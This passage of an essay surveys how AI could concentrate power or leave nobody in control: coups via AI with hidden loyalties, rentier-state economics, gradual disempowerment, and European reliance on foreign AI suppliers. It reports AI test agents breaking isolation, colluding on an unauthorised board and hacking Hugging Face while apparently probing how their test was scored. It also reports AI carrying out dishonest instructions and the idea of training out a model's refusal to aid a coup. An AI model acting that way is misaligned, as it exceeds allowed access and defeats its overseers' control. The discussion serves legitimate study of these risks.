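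Finally, a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI greatly sped up AI research, that head start could become an enormous advantage in hacking, weapons design and political strategy. A small group might then take over the army's existing machines without having to persuade any soldiers.

These routes can reinforce one another, since a company head whose AI workforce obeyed only him would find it easier to build hidden loyalties into the next system. Someone planning a coup would also not need to automate the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the other troops from intervening.

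All of this assumes AI far beyond what existed when the report came out in April 2025. The systems would have to surpass top human experts in the skills useful for seizing power, and robots would have to replace soldiers completely. The routes that rely on loyalty also require governments and armies to adopt such systems widely. Forethought notes that people disagree widely about when or whether this will happen, but considers it plausible within five or ten years.

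The closest case of exclusive access since then came in 2026, when Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release to the public. Tests by the company and by Britain's AI Security Institute had found that it could discover and exploit software weaknesses by itself. Anthropic gave it to selected partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems before others had anything similar. A private company decided who could use a dangerous capability and who got time to prepare for it. But the partners included its competitors, and in June the US government was able to take a later version away from everyone.

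There is much less evidence that AI has given rulers an obedient army. American forces used Claude in the war with Iran, but people still did the fighting, and no country is known to have replaced its soldiers with machines that could hold a capital city by themselves.

### Oil money and taxpayers

Rulers also need people's money. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran, described "rentier states", whose governments rely largely on payments from abroad, such as oil revenue. A ruler with enough oil money doesn't have to tax his people, so he has less reason to bargain with them over how he governs. He can also use the money to buy off opponents or hire more police.

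In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply this theory to AI. They argue that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. A government that builds schools gets some of the money back, because educated workers earn more and pay more tax. If AI did their work, the government would tax AI companies instead, and a school would only be an expense. Even if parents preferred human teachers, the government would have no financial reason to hire any.

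They expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse. An oil state still needs people to run its wells, ministries and army, and it has a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out.

The Intelligence Curse suggests that AI would be letting rulers do without people's cooperation if AI and other companies that serve the powerful came to supply as much of government revenue as oil or mining does in some countries. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, and mining supplies about a third of the Democratic Republic of Congo's. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

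Norway and Congo get about the same share of their revenue from natural resources. Norway is one of the richest countries in the world, while nearly three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. So we can't predict how a government will treat its people from that share alone. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong wrote that the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference.

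### What the studies of oil found

Researchers who have compared many countries disagree about whether oil harms democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income, religion and earlier form of government.

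Comparing countries can mislead, however, because a state such as Saudi Arabia might have been a monarchy even without oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, some of them from as early as 1800, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They found that countries didn't become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil, gas and minerals. Some of their tests suggested that countries became more democratic.

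Jørgen Andersen and Ross re-examined those data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They found that oil did hinder moves towards democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took over oil industries that foreign companies had controlled. This fits the theory, because before then much of the money did not reach rulers. But a result that appears only in recent decades is less certain than one that holds throughout the period.

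If their explanation is right, it matters where the profits from AI go. Carvalho expects most governments to have trouble taxing AI companies based in the United States, because those companies could book their profits in tax havens. Denmark would then lose income tax as Danes lost work, without gaining new revenue to replace it. The rentier comparison fits the American and Chinese governments better, since they could tax the largest AI companies.

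*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, repeats the rentier argument and claims that most people in states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is a poor description of Oman. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

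Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. So a ruler who doesn't need his people's taxes may still have to look after them if he fears they will revolt.

Already being a democracy may also offer some protection. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil. The Intelligence Curse cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies. But Norway gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil and needs Norwegians as soldiers, nurses and officials, so its example doesn't show what would happen to a democracy that could run without its citizens.

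### What rulers concede when revolt becomes harder

*Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a formal theory of why capitalism persists, doesn't mention AI but helps explain the role of fear. In the model, an elite decides how much wealth to share, and everyone else can accept its decision or revolt. The elite shares just enough to make revolt not worthwhile. Revolutions therefore never happen in the model, even though the possibility of one determines how much everyone else gets.

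Suppose a successful revolt would leave the people with 60 and a failed one would leave them with nothing. If a revolt has a 50% chance of succeeding, it is worth 30 to them, so the elite has to share 30 to prevent one. If surveillance and armed drones reduce the chance to 10%, the elite needs to share only 6. The people would be much poorer, but the society would look just as peaceful.

The model also gives a reason for voting rights. Unrest doesn't last, so people have little reason to trust the promises a frightened elite makes. A right to vote helps them hold the elite to those promises later. In support, *Crisis without Collapse* cites Aidt and Jensen's study of Europe between 1820 and 1938, which found that governments extended the vote when the threat of revolution was greater. If people acquired these rights because they would outlast one change in the balance of power, the rights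 might also survive AI for a while.

Carvalho draws on the same history but is less optimistic. European elites shared power partly because unrest stopped their factories, and AI could run the factories and help the state suppress the unrest. He cites Beraja and colleagues (2023), who found that Chinese local governments bought facial-recognition technology in response to unrest and that the technology helped quell it. This is evidence that AI can reduce the threat of revolt, but those governments still needed police to make arrests.

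### Would the owners still need customers?

Even if AI replaced skilled workers, the owners of advanced technology could still depend on people to buy their products. Saint-Paul (2025) examines this dependence in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*. His formal model assumes that these owners, whom he calls oligarchs, already hold political power. Each can mass-produce one good. AI does all the skilled work, but unskilled work still earns a wage. People buy one of each good in a fixed order, starting with necessities, until their money runs out. The government may tax profits and pay everyone the same basic income.

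Let l be a worker's wage income, p the price of each good, c the cost of mass-producing it, and t the tax rate on profits. In Saint-Paul's model:

number of goods each person can buy = l ÷ [p × (1 − t) + c × t]

Suppose l is 100, p is 1 and c is 0.5. Without a tax, people can buy 100 ÷ 1 = 100 goods. With a tax of 40%, they can buy 100 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 125. The oligarch who makes the 125th good wants this rate, because at a lower one nobody could afford his product, and at a higher one he would give up profit and gain nothing. The makers of the first 100 goods want no tax, since people would buy their products without one.

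How much people get depends on which oligarchs decide. If a single maker of luxuries sets policy, he supports a basic income. If the government can't collect enough tax to pay for one, he prefers to block AI and preserve skilled jobs. But if oligarchs compete by rewarding politicians, the makers of necessities win and set the tax at zero.

The model assumes that AI's owners already have political power, so it is not evidence that they would gain it. It shows that needing customers can give rulers a selfish reason to share. That reason would disappear in Carvalho's scenario, where the owners get what they want from their own robots and don't need to sell anything to anyone else.

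### Rules against helping anyone seize power

Some developers have tried to make AI able to refuse orders, as the staff of human institutions can. Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 to guide the behaviour of its AI, Claude. The constitution says that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such seizures, even at Anthropic's request, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. It also absolutely forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control of society.

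To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude is supposed to consider whether the process is fair, whether the winner would still be accountable to courts, elections and a free press, and whether the bid relies on secrecy.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, addresses the matter less directly. A 2025 version commits the company to keeping humanity in control of how AI is used. It rules out using OpenAI's models to persecute people, conduct mass surveillance, or erode participation in civic life.

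These documents show what the companies want, which may differ from what their models do. Nobody can test a model in a real coup, so the evidence is indirect, and some of it is discouraging. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues had people instruct either a human or an AI system to report dice rolls or taxable income on their behalf. The AI systems carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than the humans did. Newer models may do better, and misreporting dice rolls or income is very different from helping with a coup. But the experiment doesn't support the hope that AI systems refuse as readily as people do.

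A model can refuse to help with a plot only if it recognises the plot. Someone planning a coup could divide the work into requests that look innocent, such as scheduling drone repairs or summarising an emergency law. Plotters can deceive human staff in the same way, but officials who talk over lunch may work out the plan, while separate copies of a model might never compare their tasks.

Hidden loyalties are harder still for outsiders to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden, fairly harmless aim, then asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the aim. The fourth, which could question the model but not examine its internals or training data, did not. An army that bought a closed model might be in the fourth team's position unless its contract gave it more access.

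The rules restrain customers more firmly than the developer. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine the company's efforts to correct or retrain it, because training can go wrong in ways Claude may not notice. This is a sensible precaution, but a chief executive who wanted help with a coup could first try to have Claude's refusal trained out. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

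Governments may not want to buy AI that can refuse orders. The Pentagon asked Anthropic only for lawful uses of Claude, which would not include a coup. But since the D.C. Circuit's ruling, developers have had reason to worry that they could lose contracts if they train a model to question a commander's orders.

### Could an AI be harder to turn than a soldier?

A plotter can bribe a soldier or threaten his family, and many soldiers obey because everyone around them does. These pressures would not work the same way on an AI. If developers could train AI systems to obey the law reliably, an automated army might protect a democracy better than a human one. Forethought wants developers to build such systems.

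All copies of a model are likely to make the same choice. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 soldiers and fails if 50 refuse. If each soldier independently has a 10% chance of refusing, about 100 will, and the coup will almost certainly fail. Now suppose the coup uses 1,000 robots that all run one model, which has a 10% chance of refusing. Either all of them refuse or none does, so the coup has a 90% chance of success. Real soldiers influence one another, so the contrast is less sharp than this. But in this example, an automated army protects democracy only if its one model is very likely to refuse. If that likelihood were 99%, the coup would have a 1% chance of success.

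The law may not give such a model a clear answer either. A president might order troops to close the legislature and claim emergency powers, while the supreme court says he has no such powers. The AI would have to decide which of them was right, possibly while the president's own AI was sending it persuasive legal arguments for his side. Generals may not want machines that make such judgements. A patient ruler with a majority could also change the law first, so that even a perfectly law-abiding army would obey him.

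### The people who would still have work to do

AI runs on chips that people make, in buildings that people wire and cool. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But it accepts that robots must still improve significantly to match people at every task. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a preprint that compares current models of which jobs AI will threaten, found that their forecasts differ widely.

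As long as physical work needs people, some workers will have the power to withhold essential work that coal miners had around 1900. A few thousand electricians might stop an automated ministry within weeks by refusing to enter the data centres it runs on. Drago and Laine accept that people may keep doing manual work for a time, but expect robots to take it over.

However, this check could come to depend on only a few people well before it disappears. If a government needed only those electricians, it could pay them well and neglect everyone else, like the ruler with 10,000 technicians. It could also prepare for a strike, as Reagan's and Thatcher's governments did. Ordinary people would benefit only if the electricians cared about them enough to risk their comfortable position.

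### Votes and savings

People can vote even if their work isn't needed. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on who should be liable for what AI agents do, sets out the objection that people will still be able to elect representatives, regulate AI and redistribute the gains from it. Pensioners show that this can work, since most have stopped working but governments still court their votes.

Voters may also act before AI makes them dispensable. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that people shut out of a booming economy would be furious and might prevent the boom. They would have the most power early on, while the economy still needed their labour and the army still drew its soldiers from their families.

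AI might make votes matter less even if elections continue. In the formal model of *Polarization by Design* (2025), an elite needs majority approval for its policies but can pay to change people's views. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, a single elite divides the public faster, because when opinion is split almost evenly, it can produce a new majority by changing a few minds. Two competing elites might make the public either more or less divided, so the result depends partly on whether anyone can challenge the elite.

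An election also works only if people act on its result. A defeated president leaves office partly because officials and soldiers would stop obeying him if he stayed. If machines had replaced them and kept obeying him, he might be able to stay in office despite losing.

Property could help people who no longer earned wages. Norway's oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, and a country that owned shares in AI companies could pay its citizens from the dividends. But owners depend on courts and police to protect their property, and a ruler who could ignore an election could probably ignore ownership rights too.

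### Rival systems

Forethought accepts that if everyone had powerful AI, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could use their own AI to resist. It doubts that access will stay that wide, because training costs are rising, governments may merge projects for security, and the first company to automate its research might pull far ahead. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test.

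Rival systems would be most useful for detecting a plot. One company's AI could search another's for hidden loyalties, or warn a legislature that a general was moving drones towards the capital. But somebody with force of their own would still have to act on the warning.

An army could buy its machines from three suppliers, so that a plotter who controlled one supplier's machines would face those of the other two. This would defend well against a disloyal company, but it would not stop a president if all three suppliers had trained their machines to obey the commander-in-chief.

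## Whether dependence could leave nobody in control

Some researchers think dependence on AI could leave nobody able to direct society, not even the heads of AI companies. By contrast, when a president has machines that obey only him, a person still makes the decisions. In the researchers' scenario, people would need AI as badly as the characters in Forster's story need the Machine, and those officially in charge would have as little say over it as his Central Committee. The argument would then be wrong to conclude that someone controls society by controlling the AI.

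### How institutions could stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, sets out this possibility in six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly serve people today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way through explicit choices, such as votes and purchases, and also because these institutions can't run without human labour and thought.
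3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where institutions already reward results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Losing influence over one institution makes it easier to lose influence over the others.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

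People know that voting gives them influence, but they seldom notice the influence they have over institutions that depend on their work. Suppose managers at a benefits office set a target for rejecting claims. Some clerks will complain, and others will quietly bend a rule for a desperate family. Software given the same target would do neither, so the office would become harsher even though no minister had asked for that and no one had seized power.

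The losses could reinforce one another. Suppose AI takes over most paid work in a country. Households have less to spend, so companies focus more on selling to one another. The government gets most of its revenue from AI companies and listens to them more carefully. People spend their days with AI-made films and AI companions, and many come to feel that AI should decide more. They elect politicians who agree and who repeal the rules that kept human staff in schools and courts.

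Dependence on AI could leave even the head of a company without control. In a forum comment headed *Also very rough response*, Kulveit wrote that the person nominally in charge of a state or large corporation often serves it more than they control it. A chief executive who stops serving the company's interests can lose the job. If AI advisers prepare every option and AI staff carry out every decision, she may approve whatever keeps the company growing.

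Nobody could tell from appearances alone whether this had happened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence, so a parliament that still passes laws might no longer control what happens. The paper counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it.

### Dependence that feeds itself

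*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on national security, describes a process much like the one Kaczynski imagined, in which people hand over control one sensible decision at a time. Companies first use AI to write emails, then to run projects, and eventually to manage departments and supply chains too large for any human manager. Companies that refuse fall behind, and once AI sets the pace of business, everyone needs more AI to keep up.

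Supervision can deepen this dependence. Suppose a lender employs ten people who can each check 50 loan decisions a day. Together they can check every decision if the lender's AI makes 500 a day, but only 1% if it makes 50,000. To cope with the larger number, the lender buys a second AI system to pick out the 500 most doubtful decisions for review. The reviewers now depend on the second system to find the first one's mistakes.

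Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to lose the skills they would need to take over from AI again. They also expect that switching the AI off would become as disruptive as switching off the power grid, and that AI systems would end up with effective control.

The comparison isn't enough to support that last step. No country could do without its power grid, but engineers still decide how to run it and regulators can limit its prices. People would lose control of an AI-run economy only if they also became unable to understand or change what the AI was doing. The lender's reviewers are closer to that point than grid engineers are, because they can't tell what the second system has failed to show them.

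People could begin to lose control before AI can work without them. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 paper on how people use language models, suggests that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with fully autonomous AI. Teams that work faster and more cheaply could drive out people who work without AI, even if the teams' work poorly reflects their members' values.

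### Controllers who can't afford to choose

Competition could constrain even someone with the authority to switch an AI system off. Suppose two companies each earn 10 a year while people review their AI's decisions. If only one drops the reviews, it earns 14 and the other earns 2. If both drop them, each earns 6, because they pass the savings on to customers and expensive mistakes go uncaught.

A company earns more by dropping the reviews whatever its rival does. It earns 14 instead of 10 if the rival keeps them, and 6 instead of 2 if the rival drops them too. Both companies therefore drop the reviews and earn 6, although both chief executives would have preferred to keep the reviewers and earn 10. Each has full authority over her company's AI, but she can't use that authority to get the result she wants.

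The two companies could agree to keep their reviewers. Breaking the agreement would gain a company 4 in the first year and then cost it 4 every year once the other retaliated, so a patient company would keep its word. But the agreement would be fragile if neither could check on the other, or if one bad year could put a company out of business. A government could solve the problem by requiring reviews from both.

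States have no government above them to limit their use of AI. A general who insists that a person approve every shot may lose to one who doesn't. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no state could remove AI from its armed forces without endangering itself, and that fear of a rival could lead officials to accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of their AI. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the limit for the risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A 10% risk is about 33,000 times that limit. If two rival states each took an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 19%.

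But rivals can also restrain each other. The same paper proposes that states deter reckless AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. This assumes that leaders can still choose to stop. The pressure to delegate is therefore strongest where a single defeat is final and neither side can verify what the other is doing.

### Whether people lose what AI gains

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, shows that AI systems could become more powerful without people becoming less so. Power can mean the ability to do things, which one party can gain without taking it from anyone. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, becomes able to do much more, and so do her patients. But power can also mean power over other people, and an AI system that held such power illegitimately would disempower the people under it.

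Bales distinguishes three losses people might suffer. In domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people can no longer build good lives for themselves. In disenfranchisement, humans no longer influence the course of civilisation. Full disenfranchisement would leave no human in control, because Bales's definition excludes even a single human dictator. It need not involve poverty. In one of his examples, people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy.

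Whether an AI system's power would lead to any of these depends partly on its goals. Running civilisation would do little for a system whose goal is to give good advice on one share purchase within the next minute, but it might help one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever. AI systems would also gain by ruling people only if they were strong enough to overpower us but still needed our labour or were vulnerable to our resistance, and if force served them better than trade. Bales concludes that the matter is unsettled, but is sceptical.

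However, Bales is writing about AI systems that actively seize power. He sets aside the possibility that many systems with modest goals could together have the same effect, which is close to what Kulveit and his co-authors describe. Claimants lost influence because the benefits office no longer needed clerks, even though its software wasn't seeking power over anyone.

Chin and colleagues point out that enough disruption could make people lose control without AI gaining it. For example, if trading systems from a dozen companies reacted to one another and made food prices swing wildly, governments might be unable to keep food affordable, though no AI system would control prices either.

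### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 showed that a developer doesn't always control its own systems. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, and between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company found on 20 July that its agents were the likely attackers, and then moved to contain them.

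OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, each published a report on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

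These findings count against a simple version of the control premise. OpenAI had trained the agents, given them their task and run the test, but for several days neither OpenAI nor anyone else directed what they did. An outsider who saw the attack could have wrongly assumed that OpenAI had ordered it.

The incident was still far from a loss of control over society. Chin and colleagues stress that losing control at one level doesn't mean losing it at a higher one. OpenAI lost control of what its agents did during a test, but could still stop them. It also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Governments, courts and other companies kept working throughout.

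OpenAI could stop partly because few people depended on what it stopped. Pausing training delays a product, but if the same agents had been running hospital admissions and tax collection across a country, OpenAI would have had to choose between leaving them running and interrupting those services.

### Would the people at the top lose power too?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, doubts that gradual change would leave nobody in charge. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes he published online in 2025, he argues that the convincing versions of this scenario mostly reduce to one of two familiar risks. Either the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims people didn't intend, or a few humans end up with the power.

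Davidson argues that if AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Most people might be poor, but some would be very rich. He also asks how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would lose power. An honest AI would warn them that this was happening. There are few enough of them to reach an agreement, and because they deal with one another repeatedly, they could retaliate if it broke down. He guesses that a world where AI is aligned but all humans are disempowered is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

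In his reply, Kulveit asked whom the AI would be aligned with. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, officials may end up merely approving what the AI proposes. If it serves the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expected citizens and the rest of the state to resist that. Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't foresee losing control to an AI that served the state and change its goals. He also asked why such an AI wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people.

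Kulveit's example of hollow authority was the British monarchy. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, as they have since about the thirteenth century, but the king no longer decides how much they collect or how the government spends the money. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, James II was overthrown, and later kings gave way knowing what had happened to their predecessors. A simpler problem is that the king's power passed to ministers and members of Parliament, so the example shows that a ruler can lose power while keeping the title, but not that everybody can lose power.

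One of Kulveit's co-authors gave what seems a better reason to think leaders might knowingly give up control. A leader might agree to let an AI take over in a hundred years in exchange for wealth and power until then. Others would then feel pressure to make similar deals, because anyone who refused could fall too far behind in the meantime. Truthful advice wouldn't prevent this, since the leaders would already know what they were giving up. They might also fail to agree on how to avoid these deals, because they would have to decide how to share the gains from cooperating.

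Davidson thinks people could use AI to help them deal with a gradual loss of influence as it appeared. They would have to notice the loss first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not detect small reductions in human control until they had already given up authority. But it also says that researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. Without one, it is hard for governments to measure how far the process has gone, or for critics to show that it isn't happening.

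### Would everyone else let it happen?

Ordinary people might fight back well before then. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and his co-authors for counting only the effects that speed up disempowerment. He thinks they treat people as onlookers and neglect strikes, political movements and revolts that could slow or reverse it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise.

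He also doubts that AI would spread in the same way everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party controls companies more tightly. A country where people kept their influence could show others that disempowerment wasn't inevitable, though it might struggle to compete with countries that had delegated more to AI.

This criticism makes a smooth, worldwide slide less likely, but who would win remains unclear. Jedlička himself says the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and he expects some people to defend AI because their jobs depend on it, much like the thousands who profit from La Boétie's tyrant. Kulveit and his co-authors also expect AI-equipped security forces to be able to hold off a revolution. If those forces did so on a leader's orders, the conflict could produce a ruler where there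 had been none.

### When few rule and when nobody does

"A few people rule" and "nobody rules" can't both be true of the same matters at the same time. If forty people can decide most of what a society does, even when others resist, they rule it. But if they would lose their positions unless they approved whatever was needed to compete, they don't control society in that sense, however many servers they own. There could also be a middle case, in which a government can shut down any one company's AI, as the United States did with Fable 5, but can't end its economy's reliance on AI.

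Which outcome is more likely depends a good deal on how many controllers there are. A single controller has no rival forcing her to delegate. When Davidson tried to describe the most plausible world in which all humans lose power, he imagined about 20 leading AI companies, several competing blocs of countries and hundreds of firms adapting AI for customers. Competition may therefore not solve the problem of control, because adding suppliers reduces each one's leverage but can also make it harder for all of them to slow down.

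If a few people use AI to rule without popular support, they could later lose control themselves, leaving nobody in control. Suppose the leaders of two countries replace their soldiers and officials with AI, so that neither leader needs popular support. Because each fears the other, both let AI make military and economic decisions faster than people can follow. By the time they want to reverse this, they have already dismissed the soldiers and officials who could have helped them do it.

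A society that nobody controls could also come under someone's control. Suppose ministers have spent years approving an AI system's recommendations without understanding them, and nobody is directing policy. An executive at the company that trains the system then realises that she can change what it recommends. She could direct policy without having to defeat the officials who might once have stopped her, because they already sign whatever the system gives them.

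## Ways to depend on AI without being controlled through it

The argument fails if any of its four premises is false. A society could therefore use AI for most of its work and still govern itself if it could manage without the AI, get it elsewhere, divide control over it, or restrain whoever controls it. Each of these options has drawbacks, and a few weaken one premise by strengthening another.

### Keeping a way to work without AI

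Using less AI is the most direct way to depend less on it, but that could slow productivity growth. Boris Vujcic, vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said in December that fast, widespread adoption could add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to the euro zone's productivity growth over the next decade. Slower adoption would roughly halve the gain, according to dnoticias.pt's *IA pode adicionar até 0,4 pontos anuais à produtividade da zona euro* (2026). After ten years, a slow adopter would be about 1.5% to 2% less productive than a fast one. CNA's *AI adoption could boost euro zone productivity sharply, ECB's Vujcic says* reports that Vujcic wanted Europe to adopt AI quickly even though this exposes it to being cut off from the technology.

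Vital services could use AI but keep a fallback. They would need staff who can do the work by hand, written procedures that don't rely on AI, and regular practice. For example, the US Naval Academy dropped its course in navigating by the stars in the late 1990s but brought it back in 2015 in case satellite navigation failed.

EU law already requires some of this from financial firms. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, they must test their continuity plans at least once a year and plan how they would leave outside technology services that support critical functions. A similar law could require hospitals and tax offices to work without AI for one day a month. Vujcic said the ECB was promoting the digital euro so that Europeans keep a means of payment that outsiders can't simply switch off.

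People can stay in practice by occasionally working without AI, which reduces output less than giving it up. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI cut the work of reading scans by 44%. A clinic that worked without AI on one working day in twenty would read 44% fewer scans that day, but about 2% fewer overall.

But the clinic would get little of the benefit, because one clinic's skills hardly affect what a supplier can demand from a whole country. A private clinic that skipped the practice could also charge less than one that paid for it, so the government would probably have to require or fund it. Practice also can't replace staff who have left, so a service that has halved its workforce needs to decide in advance which work to drop, as the FAA did with flights in 1981.

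### More suppliers, and models nobody can recall

Buying from several suppliers reduces what each can demand, unless one authority can stop them all. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers. To check that they are independent, a buyer would have to ask who owns them, which government can give them orders and whose data centres they use. The buyer would also have to give the second supplier some real work, since it would otherwise learn little about whether that supplier can do the job. That means paying to test and maintain two systems, and perhaps losing a bulk discount.

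Users who have a copy of an open-weight model can keep running it even if every supplier withdraws. Nick Reiners argues that Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi perform comparably to American ones and cost much less to run (Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*). But more than 100 experts consulted by the EU's AI Office called models behind the frontier an "imperfect substitute" for the most advanced ones (European Commission (2026), in *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness*).

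Users of an open-weight model can't count on getting the next version. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned that companies may stop releasing such models, and concluded that Europe needs several providers of its own.

A customer could also negotiate a contract that guarantees long notice before a cut-off, or compensation afterwards. This would help if the supplier chose to end the service, but much less if a government ordered it to. Contracts commonly excuse a company that stops a service because the law requires it, so compensation clauses might have given European customers nothing when the US government ordered the June suspension.

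Only Washington could guarantee that it wouldn't order another suspension, and so far it has refused. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to build a Western supply chain for AI. Reiners reports that when Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign, his top request was guaranteed access to advanced chips and models. He didn't get even an informal promise.

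### Should Europe build its own models or bargain for access?

The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* describes European researchers' disagreement about how to respond to the June suspension. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy said that digital sovereignty requires being able to use critical technology during a geopolitical conflict, but doesn't require self-sufficiency. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", meaning joint European investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. She warned that countries that wait until others have built the industry will have little influence over it.

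Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe shouldn't invest more in its own AI, because it couldn't compete with models like Mythos or Fable 5. He wanted Europe to secure access to such models through contracts tied to investment in data centres, and to back those contracts with credible trade threats.

The costs support Röttger's doubts. According to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*, the European Commission thinks building frontier AI in Europe would cost hundreds of billions of euros, only partly from public funds. The investment pledges it cited as examples total €300 million, about one day of Meta's expected capital spending this year. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that the French developer Mistral had fallen far behind and that Europe lacks large data centres and enough power generation.

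Even a successful European model might not end Europe's dependence. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, says that dependence lies mainly in the infrastructure that models rely on (Euronews, 2026).

But a European model could be useful as a fallback without matching the best American ones. As the bargaining example showed, a better fallback lowers what a supplier can demand even if nobody has to use it. So Rieck could be right that Europe should build one even if Röttger is right that it can't catch up.

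Others want to bargain first. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by independent experts, covers both approaches but focuses on guaranteed access to foreign models because a European project would cost so much. The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* argues that sovereignty means "leverage and choice", not ownership.

Dada and her co-authors propose a coalition of "middle powers", such as the Netherlands and South Korea, that each control part of the AI supply chain. New technology could make any one country's part less valuable, but together the countries could bargain for access to American models. Dada and her co-authors also want Europe to invite American companies to build data centres there in return for access agreements. If the US then cut off Europe's access, those companies' data centres could sit idle.

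The proposed coalition of middle powers would work only if its members stayed in it. The United States could offer South Korea a better deal for leaving, and members that rely on American military protection would hesitate to threaten the United States. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI Initiative* suggests that Europe and like-minded partners pool resources to develop frontier AI instead. This would spread the cost, but the partners would have to agree on who could switch the system off.

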